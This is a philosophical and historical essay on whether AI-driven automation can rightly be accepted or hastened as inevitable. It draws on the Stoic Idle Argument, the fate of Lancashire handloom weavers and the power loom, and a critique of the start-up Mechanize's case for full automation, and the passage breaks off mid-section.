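# Accepting, hastening or steering AI-driven change: the ethics of treating it as fate

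## What it means to treat a change as fate

Fatalism is the view that an outcome will occur whatever anyone does. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it is the belief that machines will transform work, or human life as a whole, and that nobody can do anything about it. Some fatalists conclude that they may accept the transformation, and others that they should speed it up. Either conclusion needs a moral defence, because many of the people who would lose out are not building the technology and did not agree to it.

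Suppose an insurance company asks a software engineer to automate the claims work of forty clerks. When a friend asks whether the job bothers her, she answers that machines will do this kind of work within a few years whatever she does, so she may as well build the system, and the sooner the better.

Her answer combines a forecast (claims work will pass to machines), a statement of powerlessness (nothing she does can change that) and a permission (so she may accept the change or hasten it). Each needs its own support. Evidence for the forecast, such as the falling price of the software, does not show that she is powerless, because people like her may be causing the price to fall. Being powerless to prevent the change would not by itself permit her to accept or hasten it, just as being unable to save a dying patient does not permit a nurse to take his watch.

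### Fatalism, determinism and inevitability

In everyday use, "fatalism" means the resignation people feel about something they think is unavoidable. Philosophers usually mean that we have no power to do anything other than what we actually do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*. The engineer expects an outcome to arrive no matter how anyone behaves, and this is the sense that matters for technology. The same encyclopedia's *Causal Determinism* gives a similar definition, the thesis that all events, or at least some, are destined to occur no matter what we do.

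People often confuse treating a change as fate with causal determinism, the view that every event follows from earlier events and the laws of nature. Human choices are among the causes in a deterministic world. If the engineer protests, and her protest leads the company to retrain the clerks, a determinist will hold that earlier events produced both the protest and the retraining. He need not hold that the retraining would have happened without the protest. Determinism therefore gives no support to the claim that the change will happen whatever she does. Nor does fate require determinism, since a god might guarantee one particular outcome in a world whose other events follow no strict law.

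An inevitability claim holds that nobody can prevent one particular technology or social change, usually because too many people know how to build the technology or stand to profit from it. Technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely fixes the shape of society, offers a more sweeping reason. History and economics can provide evidence for or against an inevitability claim. Determinism is much harder to check, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone could find out if it is true. Someone who thinks a change is inevitable can still think that people can choose when it comes and who bears its burdens.

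### The Idle Argument

The idea that a forecast leaves people powerless is very old. In *On Fate*, Cicero reports an argument that philosophers called the *argos logos*, or idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. It concerns a sick man who wonders whether to send for a doctor.

1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you send for a doctor.
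2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you send for a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in sending for a doctor.

Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus … a Source for Chrysippus’ Reply to the Idle Argument?*, distinguishes two meanings of "whether or not" here. For the man who is going to recover, it means that he would recover even without the doctor, so the doctor is not necessary. For the man who is going to die, it means that he would die even with the doctor, so the doctor is not sufficient.

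Cicero adds that the argument doesn't need the word "fate". If the statement "you will recover" has been true from all eternity, the same reasoning seems to apply. This version is closest to modern talk about technology, in which people seldom mention fate but often treat a true statement about the future as already settled.

The Stoics taught that everything happens by fate, and their critics argued that this teaching would put an end to all effort. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, replied by dividing facts into simple and complex ones. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because the birth and the intercourse are fated together. If somebody says that Milo will wrestle at Olympia, it is a mistake to reply that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Similarly, if a man recovers because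 a doctor treats him, the doctor's visit is as much a part of his fate as the recovery. Translators call such pairs "condestinate" or "co-fated".

So Chrysippus keeps line 3 and rejects line 1. That a man is fated to recover doesn't mean he would recover if no doctor came. Line 2 fails in the same way for a man who dies from lack of treatment. Chrysippus can hold all this without weakening his determinism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* points out, "if I don't seek treatment, I will die" can be true even of someone whose recovery is already determined by earlier causes.

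The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fatalism instead places the fault in the step to the conclusion. Which diagnosis is right depends on how one reads "whether or not". If it means only that the man will in fact recover, lines 1 and 2 are harmless, but nothing follows about the usefulness of doctors. If it means that he would recover in either case, the conclusion follows, but line 1 is false of anyone whom a doctor cures. Neither reading gives the argument both true premises and a valid step. Logicians are still working out the details. Bledin, in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, refutes a variant of the argument and holds, against the usual view, that many sentences of this kind do not entail their main clauses.

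The reply does not show that acting would make a difference in any particular case. Some illnesses kill whatever doctors do, and we need medical knowledge to identify them. Similarly, whether the engineer's refusal would change anything depends on facts about her company, her trade and her government. Neither she nor her critics can work that out from the forecast alone.

In another of Chrysippus's examples, someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave his match without a mark on him. It would be absurd for him to fight with his hands down because of this prediction, since the forecaster based it on how well Hegesarchus guards himself. (Ferreira thinks Chrysippus aimed the example at a related objection, about praise and blame.) People can cite a forecast as a reason to skip the effort that would make it come true. Predictions that AI will soon run claims offices depend on engineers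 building the software, and predictions that it will run them well depend on someone catching the errors.

*Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (Hildebrandt, 2022) brings out a remaining worry about responsibility. Even if our acts have effects, are they really our own if earlier causes fixed them? Chrysippus compared a person to a cylinder on a slope, which needs a push to start but rolls because of its own shape. Similarly, something outside prompts us, but we act from our own characters. He would not excuse wrongdoers who, in Aulus Gellius's report, "take refuge in the inevitable nature of fate". Carneades, the sceptic who headed Plato's school a few generations later, replied that if antecedent causes necessitate everything, then nothing is in our power, and that since something plainly is in our power, not everything happens by fate.

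Philosophers still disagree about whether earlier causes determine what we do, but neither view does much to excuse the engineer. If Chrysippus is right, she is answerable for her actions even though earlier causes determined them, and if Carneades is right, she acts freely. Someone might argue instead that nobody is ever responsible for anything. That would excuse her, but it would also excuse everyone who tried to stop her, and it would give her no reason to build the system quickly.

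### What stays open when the outcome is settled

Chrysippus allowed that some outcomes, which he called simple, happen whatever a person does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a certain day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* calls this example inapt, because Socrates's death is unavoidable since he is mortal, but its date depends on what he does. Some interpreters defend the example by citing a dream in which Socrates learned the day of his death. Others object that if fate can fix any outcome in this way, and we can't tell which ones it has fixed, the lazy man can again excuse doing nothing, since his death from this illness may be a simple outcome.

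Ferreira suggests resolving this by applying "simple" and "complex" to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. We can add "whatever he does" to a broad description such as "Socrates will die", but not to one precise enough to include the causes of his death.

Whether or not Chrysippus meant this, claims that a change is inevitable become more believable as they become vaguer. "AI will change office work" is hard to deny, but it includes almost nothing that the forty clerks would want to know. A more specific claim, such as "This company will dismiss these clerks next spring without severance pay", would answer many of their questions, but it describes something that people plainly decide.

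A dying ash tree at the edge of a garden shows the same thing on a smaller scale. No treatment will stop it from coming down. But the owner can fell it this month or leave it for the January gales. He can take it down in pieces or let it drop whole across his neighbour's greenhouse, and afterwards he can pay for the glass or leave her to pay. If he does nothing and the tree destroys the greenhouse, he can truthfully tell her that the tree was coming down anyway, but that doesn't answer her complaint, which is that he could have kept it from hitting her greenhouse.

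Acting on a change in any of these ways means steering it. Steering can alter whether the change comes, when it comes, what form it takes, and who loses from it. In the case of the ash, only the first can no longer be altered. Even if an AI-driven change is inevitable, it may still be possible to alter the other three.

The Stoics compared fate to a cart with a dog tied to it. The dog can trot along willingly or be dragged. On the most natural reading, the destination is settled and the dog chooses only how to get there, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the ancient theories doubts that Chrysippus meant this, since he held that our acts help to bring outcomes about. The image fits some people's position in technological change better than others'. A technology's bearers, the people who take on its burdens and risks, may well feel tied to a cart. Its builders, who make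 the technology and profit from it, are among those pulling the cart. One person can be both, as an engineer will be if the next system automates her own job.

### Resignation, hastening and steering

Resignation means giving up attempts to steer a change because one believes they cannot succeed. It can be sensible. The owner of the ash would waste his money on a tree surgeon who promised a cure. Resignation goes wrong when people give up on more than the evidence justifies, as when a man who cannot save the tree also stops thinking about the greenhouse. Resignation also differs from calm. Stoics recommended willingly accepting whatever happens and thought that this made people happy, but a Stoic could still call a doctor, take the medicine and then be untroubled by the result.

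Alexander of Aphrodisias, an Aristotelian critic of the Stoics, proposed comparing the two ways of being wrong when we cannot find out whether anything is in our control. If we wrongly believe that we have control, the error is only one of words, because we were always going to act as we did, but if we wrongly believe that we lack it, we leave undone things that we could and should have done. Hildebrandt considers this Alexander's most successful argument against Stoic determinism, largely because it does not require him to show that determinism is false. It is enough that ordinary people cannot be certain and that some of them might grow lazy.

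The argument carries over to technology only in part. Under universal fate, a futile effort causes no avoidable loss, since nobody could have withheld it. Under an ordinary inevitability claim, people could have withheld the effort, so it wastes money and years, and if it delays a useful technology, it keeps the benefits from people who need them. One therefore has to weigh the loss from trying in vain against the loss from not trying when trying would have worked, and the balance will differ from case to case. It also matters who bears each loss, since a builder who wrongly concludes that nothing can change the outcome may leave most of the loss to other people.

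Hastening a change means acting to make it come sooner than it otherwise would. This is a kind of steering, since it alters the date, but it needs its own name because some people who hasten a change deny that anyone can steer it. That denial is hard to reconcile with what they do. If a change is fated, including its date, nobody can bring it forward, and an engineer who says "the sooner the better" is recommending something impossible. If she can bring it forward, her conduct affects the change, and she can also choose not to hasten it.

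She can still consistently hold that the outcome is fixed, that only the date is open, and that the date should be early. But fate doesn't justify bringing the date forward, so she now has to explain why early is better than late, and for whom. The clerks might have used three more years to retrain or to reach their pensions, so choosing the date partly determines who bears the losses. She might argue instead that a rival would finish the system just as soon if she refused. This is the replaceability argument, and it depends on facts about her rivals.

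Inevitability still matters, because she has to justify only the difference her conduct makes. If the clerks were bound to lose their posts in 2030 and her haste means they lose them in 2027, she has deprived them of three years of work, not the rest of their careers.

### Justifying a harm to the people it falls on

What could she say to the clerks? One possible answer is that they consented. Clerks who vote for automation in return for a share of the savings have a weak complaint when it arrives, provided that they understood the bargain and were free to refuse it. Hypothetical consent, the agreement that people would give under stated conditions, is a thinner thing, because a person who would have agreed has not agreed. (Theories of consent to risk differ over what counts as agreeing to a danger that may never materialise.)

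Or she could say that the clerks received enough compensation to be no worse off than before. Compensation can justify a loss to someone who never consented to it, as when a government takes a field for a railway and pays the farmer. It works best for losses that money can replace, and nobody can compensate a person whom the change has killed.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives another answer in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. To test a principle, we compare the objection of the person it burdens with each other person's objection to the alternatives, one at a time. An insurance company therefore cannot justify to a clerk the loss of her livelihood by adding up savings of a few pence for each of a million policyholders.

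In the garden example, the neighbour might have agreed to lose her greenhouse, or the owner might have paid her for it. Or the tree might have been about to fall on a path full of schoolchildren, and the owner could save them only by felling it onto the greenhouse. She could hardly reject a principle that allows him to save the children, though she could reasonably insist on one that also requires him to pay for the damage. The fact that the tree was dying does not justify the damage in any of these versions, but it may reduce what he owes her if the next storm would have destroyed the greenhouse anyway.

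Economists have two tests that involve compensation. A change passes the Pareto test, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it makes at least one person better off and leaves nobody worse off after any compensation is paid. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, based on 1939 work by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do.

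Suppose the claims system earns the company £3 million, costs the clerks £2 million in pay and affects nobody else. It passes the Kaldor–Hicks test even if the company pays the clerks nothing, but it passes the Pareto test only if the company pays at least £2 million to the clerks who lost it. The Kaldor–Hicks test can show that a change creates more wealth than it destroys, but this cannot justify the change to a clerk who is not compensated, because she gains nothing from money the company could have paid her.

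Anyone who pleads that a harmful change was coming anyway therefore has four questions to answer.

1. Was the change really beyond control? The answer may differ for an engineer, her company and a parliament, and people who are powerless separately may not be powerless together.
2. What could those involved still alter, if not whether the change came, then its date, its form or the division of its costs?
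3. Who consented, and did they know what they were agreeing to?
4. Who paid, whether in money, in work or in danger, and did anyone make good the loss?

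## The handloom weavers, 1808 to 1841

In 1806 about 184,000 people in Britain wove cotton on handlooms, many of them in Lancashire cottages. Employers known as manufacturers supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid by the piece. By 1860 only about 10,000 handloom weavers were left. People who think that nobody can stop AI from replacing workers often cite the weavers, because they petitioned and rioted and the power loom replaced them anyway.

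The weavers owed their earlier prosperity to machines too. From the 1770s spinning mills turned out cheap yarn, which raised demand for weavers, and weaving was easy to learn. Robert Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average 93% more than they would have if their pay had stayed at its old level of about 70% of a building labourer's. Their pay then collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, use wage figures that George Wood compiled in 1910 to put average weekly earnings at 240 old pence (£1) in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Adjusted for prices, earnings more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

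Allen gives these figures for the size of the trade:

| Year | Share of cloth from power looms | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | none | none | 37,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 108,894 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

In 1820 weavers still made nine-tenths of the cloth by hand, yet they had already lost more than half their pay. The power loom is unlikely to explain most of this early fall, although even a few machines can push down the price of cloth. The number of weavers also rose by 30% between 1806 and 1820, and war repeatedly closed the markets they sold to.

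### The petitions of 1808 and 1809

Cotton weavers had been asking Parliament for help for years before the power loom mattered. In an 1804 debate recorded in Hansard, an MP explained that a law for settling disputes between masters and weavers had fallen out of use, and that the weavers had applied for a better one in two successive sessions. In February 1808 the people of Oldham petitioned the Commons about a fall in wages that they called unprecedented.

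On 19 May 1808 the minister George Rose asked leave to bring in a bill setting a minimum rate of pay for each piece of cloth. He said he did not believe in a minimum wage himself, but that both the weavers and their masters wanted one. According to Hansard, almost nobody supported him. The MP Davies Giddy argued that high wages had drawn too many people into weaving and that a legal minimum would draw in more. Lord Milton said employers would dismiss workers, and Spencer Perceval, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, said they would keep only the best. Sir Robert Peel, himself a cotton manufacturer, denied that many masters supported the bill and blamed the closing of foreign markets. Rose withdrew the proposal the same day.

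These were serious arguments, since a minimum rate could not create demand for cloth that nobody abroad could buy. But another MP, Alexander Baring, pointed out that the loss of trade came from the Orders in Council, the British government's own restrictions on wartime shipping. The government withdrew the Orders in 1812, after manufacturers campaigned against them.

The weavers petitioned again in 1809. Giddy wanted to dismiss the petition at once because, he said, the sooner they learned to have no hope of Parliament, "the greater would be the lenity shewn to them". He was recommending resignation to people who had no vote, though Parliament could have acted. In the same debate in Hansard, Rose suggested letting magistrates settle rates, as they already did for silk weavers. Critics said that arrangement drove silk work to districts without such rules, but it shows that Parliament knew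 of an alternative to doing nothing. The House left the petition on the table. In 1813 Parliament repealed the old law that let magistrates set wages.

### The Luddites

Machine-breaking began in Nottinghamshire in 1811. The Luddites named themselves after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, and most of them worked in textile trades other than handloom weaving. In the Midlands they were framework knitters, who made stockings on frames that their trade had used for two centuries. They objected less to the frames than to employers who cut rates and sold shoddy stockings, and they broke those employers' frames. In Yorkshire they were croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, a job that shearing frames could do. Cotton weavers joined in around Manchester, where crowds attacked a power-loom mill at Middleton and burned another at Westhoughton in April 1812.

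Parliament had already passed the Frame Breaking Act in March of that year, which made destroying a stocking frame a capital crime. The poet Lord Byron spoke against it in the House of Lords. The government sent about 12,000 troops into the disturbed counties. The authorities hanged eight people at Lancaster in 1812, four of them for the fire at Westhoughton, and seventeen at York in January 1813, including three for murdering the mill owner William Horsfall. Most of those hanged had committed crimes, such as murder and robbery, that carried the death penalty before the new Act.

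The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned unions until 1824. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", and in the Midlands it won some knitters better rates for a while. None of this excuses the murder of Horsfall. The defeat of the Luddites is poor evidence that technology cannot be steered, because it took an army to defeat them. The government helped decide how fast the machines spread by posting soldiers outside mills.

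### Two inquiries

By the 1830s the power loom was the main threat to the weavers. A select committee of the Commons heard evidence about them in 1834 and 1835. It measured their decline by calculating how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a week's earnings would buy, and averaging the four. Acemoglu and Johnson report that the average fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 in 1818–1825. In the Commons debate of July 1835 (Hansard, *Hand-Loom Weavers*), the Scottish MP John Maxwell gave a figure of 81 pounds for 1834, but he described it as flour alone.

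The committee recommended a minimum wage. One supporter, William Gillon, said that respectable manufacturers would in effect set the rate, so that the worst employers could no longer undercut them. Charles Poulett Thomson, for the government, called the plan a delusion that the House should end as soon as possible. He asked how a minimum wage could remedy any of the causes of distress the committee had listed, including machinery, taxes and exports of yarn to foreign weavers. The House refused to let Maxwell bring in his bill.

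A Royal Commission followed, with the economist Nassau Senior among its members. Its 1841 report rejected wage regulation and in effect told the weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. By then this was good advice, and many followed it. The number of handloom weavers fell by two-thirds between 1835 and 1845. But the report offered them no money to make the move. In 1835 Maxwell had asked where they were supposed to go, when farming already had too many labourers and other trades kept newcomers out. The power-loom mills mostly employed women, at lower pay than handloom weavers had once earned.

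Some historians have blamed the weavers for staying in their trade. David Landes wrote of the "obstinacy and tenacity" of men who would not give up their independence for the discipline of a factory. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this as part of the explanation but point out that Lancashire had few other jobs before factory work expanded in the 1820s.

### Was the power loom unavoidable?

No single person could have prevented the development of the power loom. The clergyman Edmund Cartwright patented one in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on designs that never made a profit. He gave up after a 400-loom mill using his invention burned down, but other inventors carried on, and William Horrocks of Stockport patented a workable design in 1802.

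The timing of the power loom's arrival, though, depended on more than technology. Allen compares looms by "picks", the number of times a minute that the shuttle crosses the cloth, averaged over the working day. A good handloom weaver managed 65 and Horrocks's power loom only 35. The power loom could compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, because the women who worked it were paid less, and because a new machine for stiffening the yarn allowed one weaver and an assistant to run two looms. Only the last of these advantages was purely technical. Parliament could have limited factory hours, and in 1847 it did limit them for women and young people, but by then the handloom had almost gone.

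Allen then calculates how fast a power loom had to run to cover its costs. At the cloth prices of the weavers' best years, about 300 pence a piece, 33 picks a minute were enough. If weavers had earned only their old 70% of a labourer's wage, cloth would have cost about 245 pence and a power loom would have needed about 70 picks a minute, a speed that engineers did not reach until around 1820. He concludes that the invention might never have happened without the high wages. That may go too far, given how much Cartwright was willing to lose, but the calculation suggests that wages could move the date by a decade or two.

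The history of Ulster's linen industry supports his argument. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen. Yet in the 1840s, when they had almost replaced hand weaving in the British cotton trade, Irish weavers still made linen by hand because their wages were so low. The Famine killed or drove out many workers, wages rose, and manufacturers brought in power looms in the 1850s.

If expensive labour attracts machines, the minimum wage the weavers wanted would have brought the power loom sooner. Maxwell himself told the Commons that when wages rose, manufacturers turned to machinery. A minimum wage would have helped the weavers who kept their work, perhaps for years, but it would have needed other measures alongside it, such as shorter factory hours or money for those who left.

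### What was open to decision

An individual manufacturer could do little alone. In 1816 employers in ribbon weaving, a branch of the silk trade, agreed on a fairer way of paying their weavers. An MP said in an 1819 debate, recorded in Hansard, that "first one and then another" broke the agreement until nothing remained of it. An employer who paid more than his rivals risked losing his business to them, and could truthfully say that his own restraint would not save the trade. Parliament did not have that excuse, because it could bind all the employers at once, as the ribbon weavers were asking it to do.

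Economic opinion did not force Parliament to refuse, either. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, contrasts the 1808 debate with one in 1795, when MPs gave a minimum-wage bill a much friendlier hearing. In the decades after 1795, Parliament banned unions and then legalised them, gave up the power to regulate wages, and in 1834 passed a Poor Law meant to deny help to able-bodied people unless they entered a workhouse. A weaver Maxwell quoted in 1835 expected to end up under that law.

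The trade changed almost entirely without the weavers' consent. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, according to Acemoglu and Johnson, and that year's reform still excluded most weavers. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them weavers, gathered in Manchester to demand representation, and cavalry broke up the meeting in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

Nobody compensated the weavers either, although the idea was raised in Parliament. In 1833 Parliament had voted £20 million to slave owners for the loss of their slaves. In the 1835 debate, Gillon challenged the government to propose the same sum for the weavers and said he would gladly second it. Another MP put the number of people living by weaving at 800,000. Divided among them, £20 million comes to £25 each, or about 21 months' pay for a weaver on the 5s 6d a week that witnesses described.

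Taxpayers, many of them poor, would have paid for any grant to the weavers. Parliament had abolished the income tax in 1816 and relied heavily on taxes on everyday goods, so a grant might have taken money from labourers to give to weavers. That is a reason to fund the grant by taxing mill owners and landowners instead.

### Polanyi on the rate of change

The economic historian Karl Polanyi gave the best-known argument for slowing a change one cannot stop. In *The Great Transformation* (1944) he discussed the enclosures of Tudor England, in which landlords fenced off common land and turned fields into sheep pasture. The Crown tried for over a century to restrain them, and later historians dismissed its efforts because enclosure went ahead anyway. Polanyi replied that the Crown's achievement was to slow enclosure. He argued that the rate of a change can matter as much as its direction, and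 that we may be able to control the rate even when we can't control the direction. Whether people can bear a change depends on how fast it comes compared with how fast they can adjust, for example by finding other work.

Polanyi's argument concerns the gap between the rate of change and the rate at which people adjust, so it supports either slowing the power loom or helping the weavers adjust faster. The loom did not spread especially fast, taking about thirty years, most of a working life, to go from 5% of cotton cloth to 95%. The weavers' adjustment was slower still, because recruits kept entering the trade after pay had begun to fall and there was little other work for those who wanted to leave. Slowing the machines would have given existing weavers more time, but it would also have kept cloth more expensive for everyone who bought it, many of them poor, and it would have done little good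 if parents had used the time to train more children as weavers. Speeding up the adjustment, by paying for apprenticeships in other trades or for families to move, would have avoided both problems.

When spinning was mechanised earlier, new work was available to some of the displaced workers but not to others. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who found that workers stopped attacking spinning machines after 1779 because the growing cotton trade soon absorbed the people displaced. Allen describes a worse outcome for women across the English countryside who had spun wool at home. When the mills took that work, their families lost a second income, and nobody built weaving sheds in the Cotswolds to employ the women.

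### Engels' pause

It is less clear how far workers in general shared the weavers' fate. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared standard estimates of output and pay and found that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46%, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. He named the gap after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

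To explain the two periods, Allen built a model in which output depends on labour, capital, land and technology. Workers save nothing, landowners save about 14% of their income and capitalists about 20%. Capital and labour are poor substitutes for each other, so a 10% change in their relative cost alters the mix that employers use by only about 2%. When technology improved after 1800, the economy needed much more capital to take advantage of it. Capital was scarce, so profits rose and wages stagnated. Capitalists invested part of their profits, and by about 1850 there was enough capital for wages to grow along with output.

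Allen set the model's parameters using the division of income in 1770 and 1860. He did not use wage data from the years in between, but the model still reproduced the pause and its end at about the right dates. When he removed population growth from the model, the pause disappeared, so technology was not its only cause.

Other economic historians dispute the figures. Gregory Clark's wage series shows real earnings growing by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, which would leave hardly any pause. Allen objects to its price index and adds that a weaker pause appears even with Clark's series. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, uses Allen's wage data but still finds a smaller gap, with output per worker up 39% and real wages up 18% over the same years.

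Nicholas Crafts also distinguishes how well workers lived from what share of national income they received. Measuring living standards means adjusting pay for the prices of what workers bought, such as bread. Measuring labour's share means adjusting pay for the prices of what the country produced, then dividing the result by output per worker. The two adjustments give different answers because cotton cloth and other manufactures were getting cheaper compared with food. Using the second adjustment, Crafts finds that labour's share was 61% in 1770 and 59% in 1840, whereas Allen's figures show it falling from about 56% to 49%. Profits did take a larger share, but Crafts finds that the increase came mainly from landowners' share.

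Crafts's distinction seems right, and it weakens the claim that capitalists took the gains from workers as a class. But an average wage can rise slowly while a quarter of a million people lose most of their income. The distinction does not lessen the weavers' losses, as Crafts acknowledges when he calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers "devastating".

### The defence from later generations

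The strongest case for letting the change run its course is that later generations became far richer. Mechanised industry helped make possible the rise in wages after 1840, and many of those who gained were descendants of weavers. If Parliament had permanently protected the handloom, it would have kept their grandchildren poor. In Allen's model, the pause in wage growth may even have been necessary, since profits had to rise before capitalists could pay for the investment that later raised wages.

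This is a convincing defence of the power loom, but the weavers' supporters in 1835 were asking for a minimum wage or a grant, and Parliament could have paid for either while still letting manufacturers install the machines. The need for investment is not a decisive objection to such help either, because on Allen's savings rates, each pound that Parliament moved from landowners to weavers would have reduced investment by only about a seventh of a pound.

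Lord Dudley Stuart answered a version of the argument at the time. He told the Commons that it was no consolation to promise suffering people that lower taxes would relieve their grandchildren or great-grandchildren. A weaver who spent his last twenty years in poverty did not get those years back when his grandson found a well-paid job on the railways. He might have accepted the sacrifice for his family's sake, but nobody asked him, and his family might have gained just as much without it. Those who gained from the power loom did not compensate the weavers, but the loom could still pass the Kaldor–Hicks test because they could have done so and remained better off.

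### The comparison with AI

The weavers' history supports some warnings about AI. Economists now cite it against the assumption that workers always gain when productivity rises, as in the Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026). The economist David Ricardo held that assumption until about 1819 and then withdrew it, probably partly because of what was happening to the weavers. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative draws the lesson that workers will share in the gains from AI only if it creates new tasks for them and they have enough bargaining power.

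The comparison is much weaker as proof that resistance is hopeless. The weavers lost while they lacked the vote and, for much of the period, the right to form a union, so their failure is little evidence of what workers can do when they have both. It is also a single case, and people remember it because the weavers were displaced by machines.

Some differences between AI and the power loom make the prospect worse. Crafts warns against using the period as a precedent for a sudden shock from labour-saving technology, because productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830. If AI spreads much faster than the power loom did, people will have less time to adjust than the weavers had. The weavers' children could also find other work, because the power loom did only one kind of job. Nobody in Lancashire was trying to build machinery that could do all the work that labour did, but Ricardo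 considered that possibility in a letter of 1821 and concluded that "there would be no demand for labor".

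## Mechanize and the claim that full automation cannot be avoided

Mechanize, a start-up dedicated to "the full automation of the economy", is trying to build what Ricardo only imagined, machinery that could do all the work of labour. In *The future of AI is already written*, published in October 2025, its three founders argue that nobody can prevent this (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They begin by arguing that a company like theirs faces a false choice between building agents, which are AI systems that do a whole job by themselves, and building tools that help people do the job. Somebody, they say, will build the agents anyway.

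1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody soon invents the next.
2. Societies that have had no contact with each other arrive at the same basic technologies, so there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
3. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, attempts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that does whole jobs without people would offer such advantages.
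5. So somebody will build AI that does virtually every job.
6. So the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.
7. The benefits of full automation will probably far exceed its costs.
8. So it is better to hasten full automation than to delay it.

Most of the essay supports the first five lines. Only two short paragraphs cover the claim that automation would be good, though without that claim nobody has a reason to hasten it.

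### Simultaneous invention and isolated societies

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design on the same day. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that scientific discoveries were normally made more than once, by people working independently, and that the ones made only once needed explaining.

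These cases are good evidence that an invention rarely depends on one inventor. If Hall had died in childhood, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time, and others carried on with the power loom when Cartwright gave up. But Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry and lived in economies with demand for cheap metal. Their coincidence shows that the world could have done without either man under those conditions, but it leaves open whether chemists, investors and governments could have changed anything by acting together. A list of multiple inventions also leaves out anything that was possible in 1886 but that nobody pursued.

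Simultaneous invention also doesn't determine who profits. Someone was going to invent the telephone, but who owned it depended on patent law. On the day Bell and Gray both filed, the patent office recorded Bell's filing as the fifth and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent.

For AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that AI arrived early because people made choices that the pursuit of profit did not require. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, though it might have earned more by keeping the design secret. OpenAI started as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer.

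A single company probably can't change the date of an advance by decades. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, explained why in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Researchers had the main ideas about training neural networks long before they could use them, because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, somebody is likely to make the breakthrough soon. A given advance is therefore likely to happen within a certain period, and a single company can't move that period far. But the period still depends on what people do, since computing became cheap partly because a great many people kept paying for better chips.

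The evidence from isolated societies is weaker. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigated farming, cities with rectangular street grids, money, monarchs and bureaucracies. Barnett and colleagues compare this to octopuses and vertebrates, which separately evolved very similar eyes.

Drago points out that the Aztecs are an awkward example, because people in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never on carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He adds that the Greeks built a geared device that tracked the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody built anything so complex again until at least the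 fourteenth century AD.

Barnett and colleagues can fairly reply about the wheel that they expect convergence only where societies have similar problems and resources, and that a handcart may be little use on steep ground. But the more that local circumstances explain, the weaker the claim that technologies arrive in a fixed order. The reply also doesn't account for the Greek device. The delay of well over a thousand years mattered to everyone who lived during it, even if it may matter little in a history of civilisation as a whole.

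### How the claim narrows

Early in their essay, Barnett and colleagues predict that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order ..." whatever people choose. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Later they claim only that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming" advantages, and they say that delaying it or regulating its use "may be possible".

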